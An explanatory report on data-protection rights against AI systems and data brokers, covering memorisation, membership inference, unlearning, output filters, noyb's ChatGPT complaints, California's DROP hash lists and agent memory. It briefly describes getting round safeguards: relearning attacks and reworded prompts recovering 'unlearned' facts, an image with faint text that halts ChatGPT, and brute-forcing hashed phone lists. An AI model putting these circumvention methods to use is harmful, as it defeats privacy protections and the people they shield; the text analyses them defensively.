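Staufer applied the method to 200 people and 15 models with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters. Larger models had memorised more, and models generally had memorised more about people with a greater web presence. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database that leaves out most private individuals, so the results are better evidence about people with some public profile than about Orla.

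*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) asked AI systems to build profiles of named people and checked the facts by hand, which is closer to what happens when someone looks up a stranger. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 0%, 71% and 92% of its facts right in three set-ups, which appear to be the model on its own, with web search, and with search plus longer reasoning. In the first set-up, it refused only 10% of the requests and otherwise gave about four incorrect facts per person. If those are the set-ups, nearly everything accurate in the later profiles came from the web.

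This result is a good reason to switch off web search before testing what a model has memorized about Orla, though it comes from one older model and doesn't show that newer and larger models have memorized nothing about private people. If the false sentence disappears with search off, the developer should check the pages its search tool fetched. The CNIL notes that the source may also be a database that another company has connected to the model, in which case Orla has to send her request to that company.

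A model can also give a correct answer about a person by guessing. Staufer cites research in which models inferred traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. If a user pastes in Orla's posts, a chatbot can work out that she lives near Carrick even if its training data contained nothing about her, so deleting her from that data would not prevent the inference.

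The CNIL mentions simpler models in which the developer can look up some of the training data directly. For example, a support vector machine, an older kind of model that sorts items into categories, can keep some of its training examples whole among its parameters.

### Membership inference

If the developer has deleted its training data, it can still try to work out from the model whether that data included Orla's page. In the simplest membership inference test, the developer gives the model the page and measures how well it predicts each word. Models tend to predict text they have trained on slightly better than comparable new text, so unusually good predictions suggest that the page was in the training data.

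Large language models usually respond only slightly differently to text they were trained on than to other text. Studies in Staufer's review found that current membership inference tests, which try to detect this difference, perform barely better than chance, especially on short passages, and that relying on them can create a false sense of privacy. The EDPB still lists membership inference among the attacks that developers might test for. This is reasonable because a successful attack is evidence that a model is unsafe, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

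Here is an illustrative calculation. Suppose a test catches 5% of the pages that were in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of those that were not. Before the test, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it used Orla's page. Out of 1,000 such pages, the test would give these results:

| | Used in training | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Not flagged | 95 | 891 | 986 |
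| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 5 of the 14 flagged pages were in the training data, or about 36%. Lermen and colleagues' precision formula, without its term for wrong accounts, gives the same result:

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.36

A flag raises the developer's confidence that the page was used from 10% to 36%, so it is still more likely than not that the page was never used. If the test does not flag the page, the chance falls only to 9.6%, because 95 of the 986 unflagged pages were used. If the developer wrote to Orla "we tested the model and found no trace of your page", she would learn almost nothing about whether her page was used.

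Reducing the rate of wrong flags to 0.1% would raise the confidence that a flag is correct to 85%. Such a low rate is difficult to prove, because the developer would need many texts that it certainly never used but that otherwise resemble the training data. News reports from after the training date would not work, because the test might react to new names and events instead of to membership. The EDPB's own references include a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues titled *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*.

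Even a perfect membership test would not settle Orla's complaint, because it would show that the page was in the training data but not that the model can repeat it. A developer that still has the dataset can search it instead. The test is more useful to outsiders, or to a developer that has deleted the data, but they need the text of the page to run it.

### Retraining a model

If the developer finds that the model has memorised something about Orla, it can train a new model, alter the existing one or filter its answers. These remedies require different information about her.

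| Remedy | What the developer needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The records about her in the dataset | The next model |
| Unlearning | Examples of what the model should forget, and of what it should keep | The existing model |
| Output filter | Usually her name, and sometimes the statement to block | The answers that pass through the filter |

Retraining is the most effective of the three, according to the CNIL. The developer removes or corrects the pages and trains a new model on the revised data. It can collect requests and handle them together at the next scheduled training. The amount of work may justify taking the full three months that the GDPR allows for complex requests, and if retraining takes longer, the developer can use a filter until the new model is ready. The developer must then give its users the new version, and the CNIL suggests contracts that require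 them to use the latest one.

A retrained model will still learn from any pages that the search of the dataset missed. In the earlier example of 60 pages about Orla, a search that finds 15 of them leaves 45 for the next model to learn from. If the old model guessed a sentence that was never in the data, there is nothing to delete, and the new model may make the same guess.

Some systems reduce the retraining that a deletion requires by dividing the training data. If a developer splits its data into 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, a deletion affects only one of the 20 models. But each model then learns from only a twentieth of the text, which is a serious drawback for a general-purpose chatbot. The developer also has to choose this design before it gets any requests.

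What Orla can demand depends partly on the resources a remedy would take. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm it could do against the computing power, staff time and money needed for a remedy, and its environmental impact. In one of its examples, a public figure wants to be removed from a language model that gives correct information about public figures' roles. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, a model for insurance companies reveals how much a man received for his claim. The developer must in principle offer him a solution, even though he did not object when his data was collected. The CNIL also gives weight to false statements that accuse people of wrongdoing, which helps Orla if readers take the chatbot to mean that she caused the crash. She is probably not entitled to a new model, though, if a filter works well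 enough.

### Unlearning

Unlearning changes the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The developer prepares a forget set, with text that the model should lose, and a retain set, with text that it should still handle well. A basic method then trains the model to reduce the combined error

L = L_retain − λL_forget

where λ determines how strongly the developer pushes the model to forget. Because of the minus sign, each training step makes the model worse at predicting the forget set while the other term keeps it good at the rest. Other methods look for the parameters that contribute most to recalling a particular fact and change only those, or train a second model to imitate the first on everything except the data to forget.

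The forget set needs sentences that connect the name "Orla Brandt" with driving the car, not just the name. It needs them in several wordings, because a model that has forgotten one sentence may still produce a paraphrase. The retain set should contain material about other women with her name, or the model may forget them too. Staufer points out that existing methods assume somebody has already compiled the forget set, although finding out what the model holds about a person is often harder. For someone with a lot to erase, the forget set amounts to a dossier of the facts she wants gone, and the developer should delete it afterwards.

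In studies that Staufer reviews, researchers recovered supposedly unlearned information by training the model further (a relearning attack) or by wording prompts to get around its restrictions. It is also hard to confirm that a model has lost a fact completely, because models store related facts in overlapping parameters. These findings suggest that unlearning often makes a fact harder to reach without removing it. The methods don't guarantee removal, except for retraining from scratch or on divided data.

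Unlearning could help Orla even if a determined researcher can still recover the sentence saying she was the driver. She mainly wants to stop neighbours and employers from reading it, and they will type her name into a chatbot without any special tricks. But if the developer has tested only the question she originally asked, it should not tell her that it has erased the data or tell a regulator that the model is now anonymous. It should first test paraphrases, known attacks and, if it publishes the model for others to train further, a relearning attack.

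### Filters and lists of names

An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it and blocks or rewrites part of it. It doesn't change the model, so it is quick to add and easy to remove, but it has no effect on downloaded copies that run without it. The CNIL accepts filters where retraining is disproportionate, if the developer shows that they work and that users can't get round them.

A developer can filter a model's output using either a list of the names of people who have made requests or a general rule that applies to everyone. A general rule might detect names and other personal details and replace them when the system doesn't need to produce them. The CNIL prefers general rules. If a developer has to use a list, it should keep the list secure and check what information the filter reveals.

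A filter can reveal who is on its list even if nobody steals the list. Suppose a chatbot describes everybody named in the newspaper's report except Orla. Anyone who tries all the names can infer that she has objected. The CNIL describes a subtler case, in which a filter changes the statistical pattern of the answers enough to make a membership inference attack more successful. The attacker might then learn both that the developer had data about her and that she wanted it removed, and a former husband, for example, could be more interested in this than in the crash.

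General rules avoid this problem and protect people who have never heard of the developer, but they depend on software that recognises names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, 2025) tested 12 language models on more than 12,000 real names in ambiguous contexts. Their detection rate was 20 to 40 percent or percentage points lower than for more recognisable names. When the text also contained instruction-like phrases, Clio, Anthropic's tool for drawing general insights from conversations with its chatbot, became four times as likely to ignore the ambiguous names. A general filter could therefore protect Orla Brandt reliably but fail someone whose surname is also the name of a town.

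General rules suit some products better than others. A program that summarises medical research rarely needs to name private people, so its developer can remove their names from every answer. A general chatbot has to discuss politicians and authors, so its developer has to define who counts as a public figure. A crude rule might include Orla because she was once in the newspaper.

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, has accepted a denylist in a more limited setting. In October 2025 it finished auditing LLMoin, an AI system used by the city's administration. LLMoin combines a denylist with a step that sorts prompts by what the user wants, so the city can act on objections, corrections and deletions without changing the underlying language model. The authority considered these safeguards sufficient because only a limited group of staff use the system. A list is much harder to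 keep secret in a public chatbot with millions of users, some of whom look for gaps in it.

### The names that ChatGPT would not output

In late November 2024, people noticed that whenever ChatGPT was about to write "David Mayer", it displayed an error message and ended the conversation. Users soon found other names with the same effect, and Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names did not trigger the error in OpenAI's tools for software developers, so the block was in a filter outside the model.

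The filter probably dates from 2023. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed misconduct at a company. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within the 28 days he had given it. Turley, an American law professor, had written about how ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him, along with a newspaper article.

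OpenAI's attempt to protect these people drew attention to them. Users on Reddit and other sites worked together to compile the list by trying names, and journalists then looked into why each person might be on it. The CNIL's warning about lists applies here, although users found these names without statistical methods.

The public also drew wrong conclusions from the list of blocked names, which did not reliably show who had made a legal demand. Some users connected the David Mayer block with David Mayer de Rothschild, but Ars Technica found no evidence for this. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it removed the block. Turley said he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI over false statements, was not blocked.

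The block affected everyone with one of the names. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not use ChatGPT to sort a class list, and any David Mayer would have had the same trouble getting help with his own CV. Other people could also exploit the filter. The engineer Riley Goodside put "David Mayer" in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, without the user knowing why. A website owner could have added a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

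Blocking the claim that Orla was driving could do less damage than blocking her name. The filter would need to recognise the claim in many wordings and identify which Orla Brandt the user means, perhaps from her town or the date of the crash. The developer would therefore hold more information about her than a name filter needs. That seems a reasonable trade-off, because other women called Orla Brandt could keep using the chatbot and she could still ask it about herself. The developer would have to decide separately whether to keep her name to exclude her from future data collection.

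### Two complaints about false answers

The privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI that test whether people can have a chatbot's answers corrected. It filed the first in Austria on 29 April 2024 for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, told Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him. According to the complaint, he asked OpenAI to stop this, and OpenAI replied that it was impossible. He also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what data it held about him or where the wrong date came from.

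Hood's case suggests that OpenAI could already suppress a person's name altogether, but it apparently had no way to change one date without affecting its other answers about Schrems. A filter might have caught the wrong date, but the model could then have produced another wrong one. To correct the answer reliably, OpenAI would have had to give the system the true date, either through further training or in a note that it looks up before answering.

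The case has moved slowly, and noyb still listed it as pending in late 2025. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator attempted conciliation in May 2024, and OpenAI replied to the access request that June, but noyb thought the reply was still incomplete. In September the Austrian regulator decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and by January 2025 the case was with a complaints unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

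The second complainant, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, is a private citizen in Norway. He asked ChatGPT who he was and read that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened. The story was more believable to anyone who knew him slightly because some details matched his life. It gave the correct home town and number of sons, and noyb (2025) describes the age gap between the murdered boys in the story as very close to the gap between his own sons.

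Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply. In March 2025, noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to make OpenAI delete the false answer and fine-tune its model (train it further on selected examples) to give accurate results about him. It also asked the regulator to temporarily restrict OpenAI's use of his data, and suggested a fine. The complaint relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. OpenAI warns users that its answers may be wrong, which noyb treats as an admission that the company does not comply.

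Holmen's case is harder to fix than Schrems's because there may be no false record to find. If no website ever accused Holmen of murder, a perfect search of OpenAI's dataset would find nothing to remove, and a new model trained on it could still generate a false story about another crime. noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT has since gained web search, which may make the story less likely to reappear. But that does not change what the model might produce without search, and the original conversation still exists.

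The most promising correction for someone like Holmen is to train the model to decline questions about people it has too little information on. OpenAI would not need his name, his children's ages or proof of his innocence, and the change would also protect people who have not yet discovered what a chatbot makes up about them. The model would sometimes refuse a question it could have answered correctly, but that is a small drawback compared with falsely calling someone a murderer. The model does have some information about Schrems, so OpenAI would still need his correct date of birth or a rule against giving dates of birth.

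Although noyb argued that the Norwegian regulator could handle Holmen's complaint itself, the Irish DPC had become the lead authority by June 2025. In November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb still listed the case as pending.

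## Keeping an opt-out in force

Deleting someone's data only helps until the organisation collects the same data again. Suppose a data broker erases its file on Daniel Walsh but buys a new batch of records every month, and each batch has a 10% chance of including him. The chance that the broker has him on file again within a year is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

To honour an opt-out, a data broker has to recognise the person in each new batch of data, so it has to keep some information about them. The suppression list it checks new data against is therefore itself a record of the people who opted out.

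An opt-out request may lead a company to start a record on someone it had no data on. When van Kempen and colleagues sent opt-out requests for an invented woman, 66 brokers replied that they had no data on her, and 11 of those added her to an "opt-out list". The researchers think brokers should record such requests, because otherwise nothing stops them from collecting the person's data later. Senate Bill 923 similarly lets businesses in general keep a suppression list so that newly bought data does not undo a deletion, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

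The list should contain as little as possible while still catching the data when it returns. For Orla Brandt's newspaper page, the developer could store only the web address. The address need not name her, but it would miss a copy of the article on another site. Storing her name would catch the copy but also block pages about other women called Orla Brandt. Brokers have an easier task because their records are rows of phone numbers and email addresses that software can compare exactly. California has built a statewide system on such comparisons.

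### California's deletion platform

The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, opened to the public on 1 January 2026. With one request, a California resident can tell every registered data broker, more than 600 companies, to delete their data and stop selling it. Brokers had to start processing the requests on 1 August 2026. CalPrivacy's *Text of Regulations* sets out the procedure.

Suppose Daniel lives in Sacramento. He first has to prove that he is a California resident through a gateway run by the state's technology department. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), the platform stores only the result of this check, so he has to enter some of the same details again for the request. He gives his name, date of birth, ZIP code, email address and phone number. He may add his phone's advertising ID, his television's ID and his car's identification number, which some brokers use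 to file their records. Brokers may not contact him to verify the request, which removes an obstacle, since many brokers unlawfully verified opt-outs that people sent them directly.

The platform then hashes his details, using the kind of one-way calculation that Transport for London applied to phone addresses, and sorts the hashes into separate lists. *Working with the data*, CalPrivacy's technical guide for brokers, describes lists for email addresses, phone numbers, advertising IDs and television IDs. Another list combines name, date of birth and postcode, and a further one combines name and car number. Each row contains only a hash and a reference code. *DROP Update*, a set of CalPrivacy slides, presents the separate lists as a way to connect people with their records without exposing too much about them.

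At least once every 45 days, each broker downloads the lists that correspond to the data it holds. It cannot read the entries, so it has to hash its own records and look for identical results. The two sides must first write everything in the same way:

| Detail | In the broker's file | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Daniel Walsh | daniel, walsh |
| Date of birth | July 4, 1985 | 19850704 |
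| Postcode | 95814-2201 | 95814 |
| Phone number | +1 (916) 555-0142 | 9165550142 |
| Email address | Dan.Walsh@Example.com | dan.walsh@example.com |

For a phone number or an email address, the broker hashes the standardised text once. For the list that combines name, date of birth and postcode, it hashes each part, joins the four results and hashes them again:

h = H(H(daniel) ‖ H(walsh) ‖ H(19850704) ‖ H(95814))

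Here H is the SHA-256 hash function, and ‖ joins results end to end. If h is on the list, the broker has found a match.

A match has to be exact. If the broker lists Daniel as "Dan Walsh" or at his previous postcode, h comes out completely different, and the broker cannot see that the other three parts agree. CalPrivacy first proposed that a broker act when more than half of the details matched, but its *Final Statement of Reasons and Update to Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the agency dropped this rule after commenters warned that brokers would act on the data of people who had never made a request. Exact matching has better precision, which protects Daniel's namesakes, but worse recall, so it misses more of his own records.

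A broker may also find Daniel through his phone number or email address. But a broker that has both for everybody in its files may download only one of the two lists. Suppose it has his current phone number and an email address he gave up years ago. If it downloads only the email list, it will not find him. He can add old email addresses to his request, but that means giving the platform more information about himself.

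Sometimes one detail matches several people. If Daniel shares a landline with his sister, the broker cannot tell which of them made the request. It must then stop selling or sharing data about both of them, but it need not delete either file. The unrequested opt-out does his sister little harm, but Daniel may not get the deletion he wanted.

When the match is clear, the broker must delete everything it has linked to the matching detail, including guesses about Daniel such as his likely income, and must tell its contractors to do the same. It may keep data that the law exempts, such as some public records, and data that he gave it directly as a customer. It can leave backup copies alone until it restores or uses them. De-identifying the data or merging it into totals also counts as deletion, so a record that some man in Sacramento bought a truck may survive.

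The broker must also keep the minimum information it needs to honour the request in future. If it found no match, it must save the hashed list and compare new records with it before selling or sharing them. A broker that has never had any data on Daniel therefore keeps a hash of his phone number until he cancels his request or the company leaves the business. CalPrivacy's *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026), a draft from August, would define this stored information as a suppression list and let brokers keep it solely to comply with the deletion law. Current rules already ban most other uses.

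### The first results

California's DROP platform had 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks (PPC Land, *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*). The total had passed 325,000 by July (CalPrivacy, 2026, *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?*) and 600,000 by 24 November (Smalley, 2026, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*). That is still less than 2% of the roughly 35 million Californians who use the internet.

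In early October, CalPrivacy reported that 99% of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. It described these as results from the first three months, although brokers had been processing requests for only about two. The November figure was an average of more than 200 deletions per user.

These numbers are surprisingly high, given that only 22 of 454 brokers supplied any data in van Kempen and colleagues' first study. That study covered one researcher, who may not be typical, but the contrast suggests that brokers hold much more about people than they disclose when asked for a copy. The platform also makes it harder for a broker to avoid a request by ignoring an email or doubting the sender's identity. A broker that fails to process requests risks a penalty of $200 per person per day, or $120 million a day for 600,000 people.

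But Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, an article on a privacy company's blog, points out that the count relies on brokers' own reports and treats the deletion of one field the same as the deletion of a full profile. The August draft would confirm that a broker should report "deleted" even if it lawfully keeps part of the file. The average can also be higher than the number of brokers reporting deletions, because each phone number or email address has its own reference code, so one broker might report two deletions for one person.

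Independent audits could settle some of these doubts. The law requires every broker to be audited every three years from 2028, and CalPrivacy began formal rulemaking on the details on 13 November 2026. Under the August draft, the first audits would cover the two years from 1 August 2026, with reports due by 1 November 2028. Tobin suggests that auditors compare a sample of reported deletions with the data the broker still holds. Until somebody does that, the figures are good evidence that brokers are taking part but weaker evidence that they have deleted the data.

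Van Kempen and colleagues note that the platform also excludes former residents and people who have died, and that children need a parent, guardian or other authorised agent to act for them. Because the platform applies only to data brokers, it does not obviously cover an AI developer that trains its own model on scraped pages.

### How to reverse a hash

CalPrivacy tells residents that hashing makes their data inaccessible to anyone in the state government, and that a broker learns whose records to delete only if there is a match. The second claim holds only for brokers that follow the rules, since a broker or a thief could work out what is on the list without a match.

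Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but anybody can run it forwards on a guess. After standardisation, a phone number is ten digits long, so there are at most 10 billion of them. A computer that tries a billion guesses a second, which a single good graphics card can exceed, needs

10,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10 seconds

to hash every possible number. It can compare each result with the whole list as it goes, so those ten seconds expose the phone number of everyone on it.

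The combined list is hardly safer for someone whose name the attacker knows. A century has about 36,500 possible birth dates and there are at most 100,000 five-digit postcodes, so there are at most 3.65 billion combinations. Orla's former husband already knows her birthday, but a stranger could find a person's date of birth and postcode in about four seconds by trying every combination. An advertising ID is much harder to guess because it has 32 characters, each with 16 possibilities.

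| What the attacker is looking for | Possible values | Time at a billion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| A phone number | 10 billion | 10 seconds |
| The birth date and postcode of a person with a known name | 3.65 billion | About 4 seconds |
| An advertising ID | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

Hashing protects long random codes well but short, predictable facts badly. Email addresses fall in between. Nobody can try every possible address, but an attacker can hash the billions that have already leaked from other companies and look for matches.

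The usual defence is a salt, like the one Transport for London used. DataGrail's *Hashing Algorithm*, a software company's guide to the platform, lists the steps as standardising the value, encoding it as bytes, applying SHA-256 and rewriting the result as text, none of which adds a salt. A single salt would protect the list only from outsiders. Every broker would need to know it to hash its own records, so any of more than 600 brokers could make the same guesses.

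A different salt for each entry would delay a determined attacker by only about ten weeks. With 600,000 phone numbers on the list, trying 10 billion guesses for each would take 69 days instead of ten seconds. An honest broker would also have to hash its whole file again for every entry, which would take nearly 17 hours at the same speed if the file held 100 million phone numbers.

Someone who reversed the hashes in the phone list would learn which numbers belong to people who asked brokers to delete their data. That is less serious than a leak of medical records, but a list of working numbers is useful to marketers and fraudsters. Keeping phone numbers and email addresses in separate lists limits the damage, because the phone list doesn't show which email address belongs to the same person. The law also forbids brokers from selling the information or using it for other purposes, and requires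 them to keep it secure. CalPrivacy considered other methods commenters suggested but chose hashing, which it judged widely used, secure and accessible. One alternative is private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

Under European law, a hashed phone number is pseudonymised, not anonymous. Hashing is still better than sending the numbers as plain text, because employees can't read them casually and anyone who misuses them has to do so deliberately. The same number always produces the same characters, which makes matching possible but also lets someone identify a number by hashing guesses and comparing the results. Residents deserve a more accurate explanation than CalPrivacy's description of hashing as a form of encryption that produces random characters.

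### Three ways to refuse AI training

No AI developer has to check a shared list like California's before training a model. People who want to keep their data out of training have to rely on an account setting, an objection form, or a website or browser signal, and each requires different information about them.

| Opt-out | What the organisation has to know | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Account setting | Which account it applies to | What other users write about the person, and pages from elsewhere |
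| Objection form for people without an account | Enough details to find the person, such as a name, a web address or a picture | Anything those details do not match |
| Signal on a website or in a browser | Only the website or the browser | Pages the person does not control, and copies on other sites |

An opt-out is simplest to keep in force when it is an account setting. If Orla switches off training in her chatbot account, the developer stores that choice with the account and leaves out her conversations from then on. She only has to log in to verify herself, and the account can be under a made-up name. But if her former husband pastes her old messages into his own account to ask for advice, whether the developer may train on them depends on his setting. Orla can't control that setting and will probably never know what it is.

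An objection form can also cover people without accounts, but the organisation then has to find them without an account to go by. Meta's European process shows the difficulty. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on public posts and comments by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, and on what people ask its chatbot. It had postponed an earlier plan in June 2024 after Ireland's Data Protection Commission intervened. Meta promised to honour objections that users submitted through a form, and it had a separate form for people without accounts. Training began on 27 May 2025.

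Users who objected got more protection than non-users, because Meta can exclude everything a user's account has posted in public, whereas a non-user can appear only in other people's posts. Meta acknowledged in its privacy notice that it might still process information about people who had objected or had never joined, for example if someone else shared a photo of them or mentioned them in a caption. If Orla's cousin posts a picture of her in a plaster cast with the caption "poor Orla after the crash", neither form would reliably keep it out of training.

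Meta could close this gap only by recognising her in other people's posts. It would have to keep her name on a suppression list and search every caption for it, and the search would still miss this caption, which gives only her first name. To find the photo, Meta would have to compare her face with every face users upload, which few people who object to AI training would want.

An earlier Meta form required people to find the data themselves. In 2023, Meta told artists who used it to request deletion of their data that it could not process the request without evidence that its AI had produced their personal information. Such evidence is useful for deciding whether to change a model, but it makes little sense to require it from people opting out of future training, since they are trying to prevent such output.

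The main legal dispute was whether an opt-out was enough. According to noyb, Meta needed people's consent in advance and could not rely on legitimate interest. A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the higher regional court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May 2025. After the brief examination that urgent proceedings allow, it accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, partly because users could object or make their posts private. That reasoning is much weaker for people who appear in a friend's public post, because they can't change the friend's settings and Meta may not link their objection to the post.

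An opt-out signal works without identifying anyone because it is attached to a place online rather than to a person. The most common is robots.txt, a small file in which a website's owner lists unwanted crawlers and the pages they should avoid. If Orla runs her own blog, she can use the file to ask the crawlers of named AI companies to stay away. A developer that obeys it never collects the blog, so it does not need her name, proof of identity or a suppression list. The opt-out stays in force for as long as she leaves the file in place.

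However, the newspaper decides what goes into its own file. It may allow AI crawlers because a developer pays it, or block them all for commercial reasons, and Orla has no say. The file that Orla added also has no effect on copies elsewhere or on pages that a developer had already collected, and a crawler can ignore it. A browser signal such as Caleb's covers even less training data, because it doesn't apply to articles that other people write about him.

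The CNIL has changed its advice on how developers should handle objections to scraping. Its 2024 draft recommended an objection list, on which people could register before a developer collected their data. In its current text, it only encourages developers to create technical ways to honour objections in advance. It compares these with copyright opt-outs, and says developers could adapt "rejection list" mechanisms where appropriate.

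The new wording gives developers more choice but less reason to build anything. There was a good case against a general list of names, because it would put the names of everyone who wants to avoid attention in one place. But the copyright tools that the CNIL offers as a comparison serve people who own a website or a work. A person whom others write about owns neither, so some kind of list is the only one of these methods that could help with Orla's newspaper page. A list of web addresses would be safest, because it need not record who asked.

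### Foresight and the patients who could not opt out

In all these cases the organisation can honour an opt-out if it learns enough about the person. England's National Health Service (NHS) knows exactly which patients have opted out, but it did not apply their opt-outs to an AI model called Foresight, because it had removed the patients' identities from the training data.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London developed Foresight to predict what will happen to a patient next, such as a hospital admission or a new diagnosis. It learns from the order of events in medical records much as a language model learns from the order of words. In May 2025 they announced a national version, trained on some 10 billion events, including hospital visits and vaccinations, from the records of about 57 million people in England between November 2018 and the end of 2023. The researchers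 trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment, a computer system where approved researchers can analyse records but cannot take them away. NHS England allowed them to use the model only for research related to Covid-19.

Patients in England can register a national data opt-out, which stops the health service from using their confidential information for research and planning. More than three million have done so. The opt-out applies to information that identifies a patient. NHS England argued that the training data did not identify patients, because it had removed names, addresses and other direct identifiers. It also pointed out that the model and the data stayed under its control.

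Critics doubted that the data was anonymous. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at the University of Oxford, argued that the detail that makes such records valuable for AI also makes them very hard to anonymise. If Orla's crash had happened in England, her record would include a broken wrist on 3 March 2019. Anyone who knew about that injury and the dates of her two operations could probably pick her out among the 57 million. The secure environment protects her from a leak, so a stranger is unlikely to get the chance to try. But a patient who opts out may object to the use itself, even if the NHS keeps the data secure.

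Family doctors raised a separate objection. Their surgeries had supplied some of the data for Covid-19 research. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners complained that nobody had consulted it about training an AI model on these records. NHS England paused the project in June 2025 while its data protection officer looked into the complaint.

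The official reasoning is consistent with the wording of the opt-out, but it depends on the order in which NHS England processed the data. If NHS England had removed the patients who opted out before it removed the identifiers, the opt-outs would have worked. It routinely removes these patients when it gives researchers identifiable data, by checking each patient's NHS number against the opt-out list. To connect a patient's records across several datasets, it also had to give the patient the same code in each one. It could have converted the numbers on the opt-out list into the same codes and dropped the matching records, without showing researchers any names.

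Leaving out three million people would have removed a little over 5% of the project's patients. If opt-outs are much more common in some groups than in others, the model might predict less accurately for those groups. That risk is a reason to weigh the opt-outs against the quality of the research, and to tell patients the result, but it does not make the opt-outs impossible to apply.

Patients have one opt-out that takes effect earlier, the "Type 1" opt-out, which they can ask their surgery to register. It stops identifiable records from leaving the surgery for purposes other than the patient's care. This works because the surgery applies it while the name is still on the record. It does not cover hospital data or recall records the surgery has already sent. If a patient objects only after hearing about Foresight, NHS England would have to find the coded record and retrain the model without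 it.

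## Requests about AI agents and requests sent by them

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks such as booking travel or answering email. It spreads information about people across several data stores, with no common identifier, such as an NHS number, to link the records about each person. Most of these stores belong to the agent's user and contain information about other people only incidentally.

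Suppose Orla Brandt works at a surveying firm with Declan Moore, who asks his AI assistant to plan the week's site visits. The assistant reads his calendar and Orla's emails to him, then saves a note that Orla has found driving painful since her second wrist operation.

### Where an agent keeps personal data

A language model does not retain information between conversations, so developers add memory as a separate component. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, divides this memory into working memory and activity logs. Working memory includes the current task, facts about the user, examples of past tasks and rules the agent has refined for itself. The logs record what each part of the system did and which data it opened.

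| Store | What it might hold about Orla | Filed under | Can someone search it for her name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Declan's question about her | Declan's account | Yes, if the provider has a text search |
| Long-term memory | The note about her wrist | Declan's account, or a task or case | Yes within his account; across all accounts only with a tool built for it |
| Connected mailbox and files | Her emails to Declan | The mailbox or folder | Yes, by whoever controls the mailbox |
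| Tool records | A calendar query that contained her name | The task, the time or the outside service | Only if the query or result included her name |
| Search index | A coded version of her emails | The passage, usually with a label for the user | Unreliably |

The last row is unreliable because many agents use an index that searches by meaning. Software gives each passage a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "Orla Brandt" returns the passages with the closest numbers, which may include emails about another surveyor and omit an email that calls her "O." The firm should also search the underlying text.

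The AEPD describes two extremes for organising an agent's memory. A company can keep everything in one repository or divide it by purpose, case and user. Dividing it keeps what the agent learned on one task out of another and makes Declan's own access request simple, but answering Orla's request then requires a search of every compartment. When one language model serves many tasks, its logs collect the prompts from all of them in one place. This makes it easy for the firm to find Orla's data, but also for anyone who breaks in.

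An agent's memory is much easier to correct than a trained model, since somebody can open the note and edit it. But the agent may already have used the incorrect information. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* gives the example of a lettings company whose agent rates a prospective tenant using incorrect information. A future agent might draw on a vast number of datasets and add its own inferences, leaving the company unable to find the original error or all of its effects. If Declan's assistant has copied a mistake about Orla into a project plan, correcting the note leaves the plan wrong. The activity logs can show where the information went, so they are worth keeping for a while, although they also hold her data.

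Deletion rules depend on the product. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), when a consumer deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from their view immediately, and OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. In the versions for large workplaces and universities, administrators decide how long to keep conversations. A saved memory can be a separate record from the conversation that produced it, so a user who wants to remove a fact needs to check both.

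### Who has to answer

If the surveying firm supplies Declan's assistant, the firm is normally the controller, since it chose the tool and the purpose. The company that runs the agent is a processor, which handles data on the firm's instructions. The AEPD adds that the provider of an outside service may also want the data for its own purposes, such as retraining a language model, and the firm must watch for this. Orla should write to the firm, which can require the company running the agent to help it search.

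The answer is less clear for consumer products. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so Declan does not have to answer Orla's request about the notes he keeps for himself. The provider cannot rely on that exemption, and it will usually be a controller because it decides how the memory works and what else happens to the data. The AEPD's guidance does not cover domestic use. The ICO expects suppliers to handle much of the governance, because few members of the public could manage an agent's safeguards without help.

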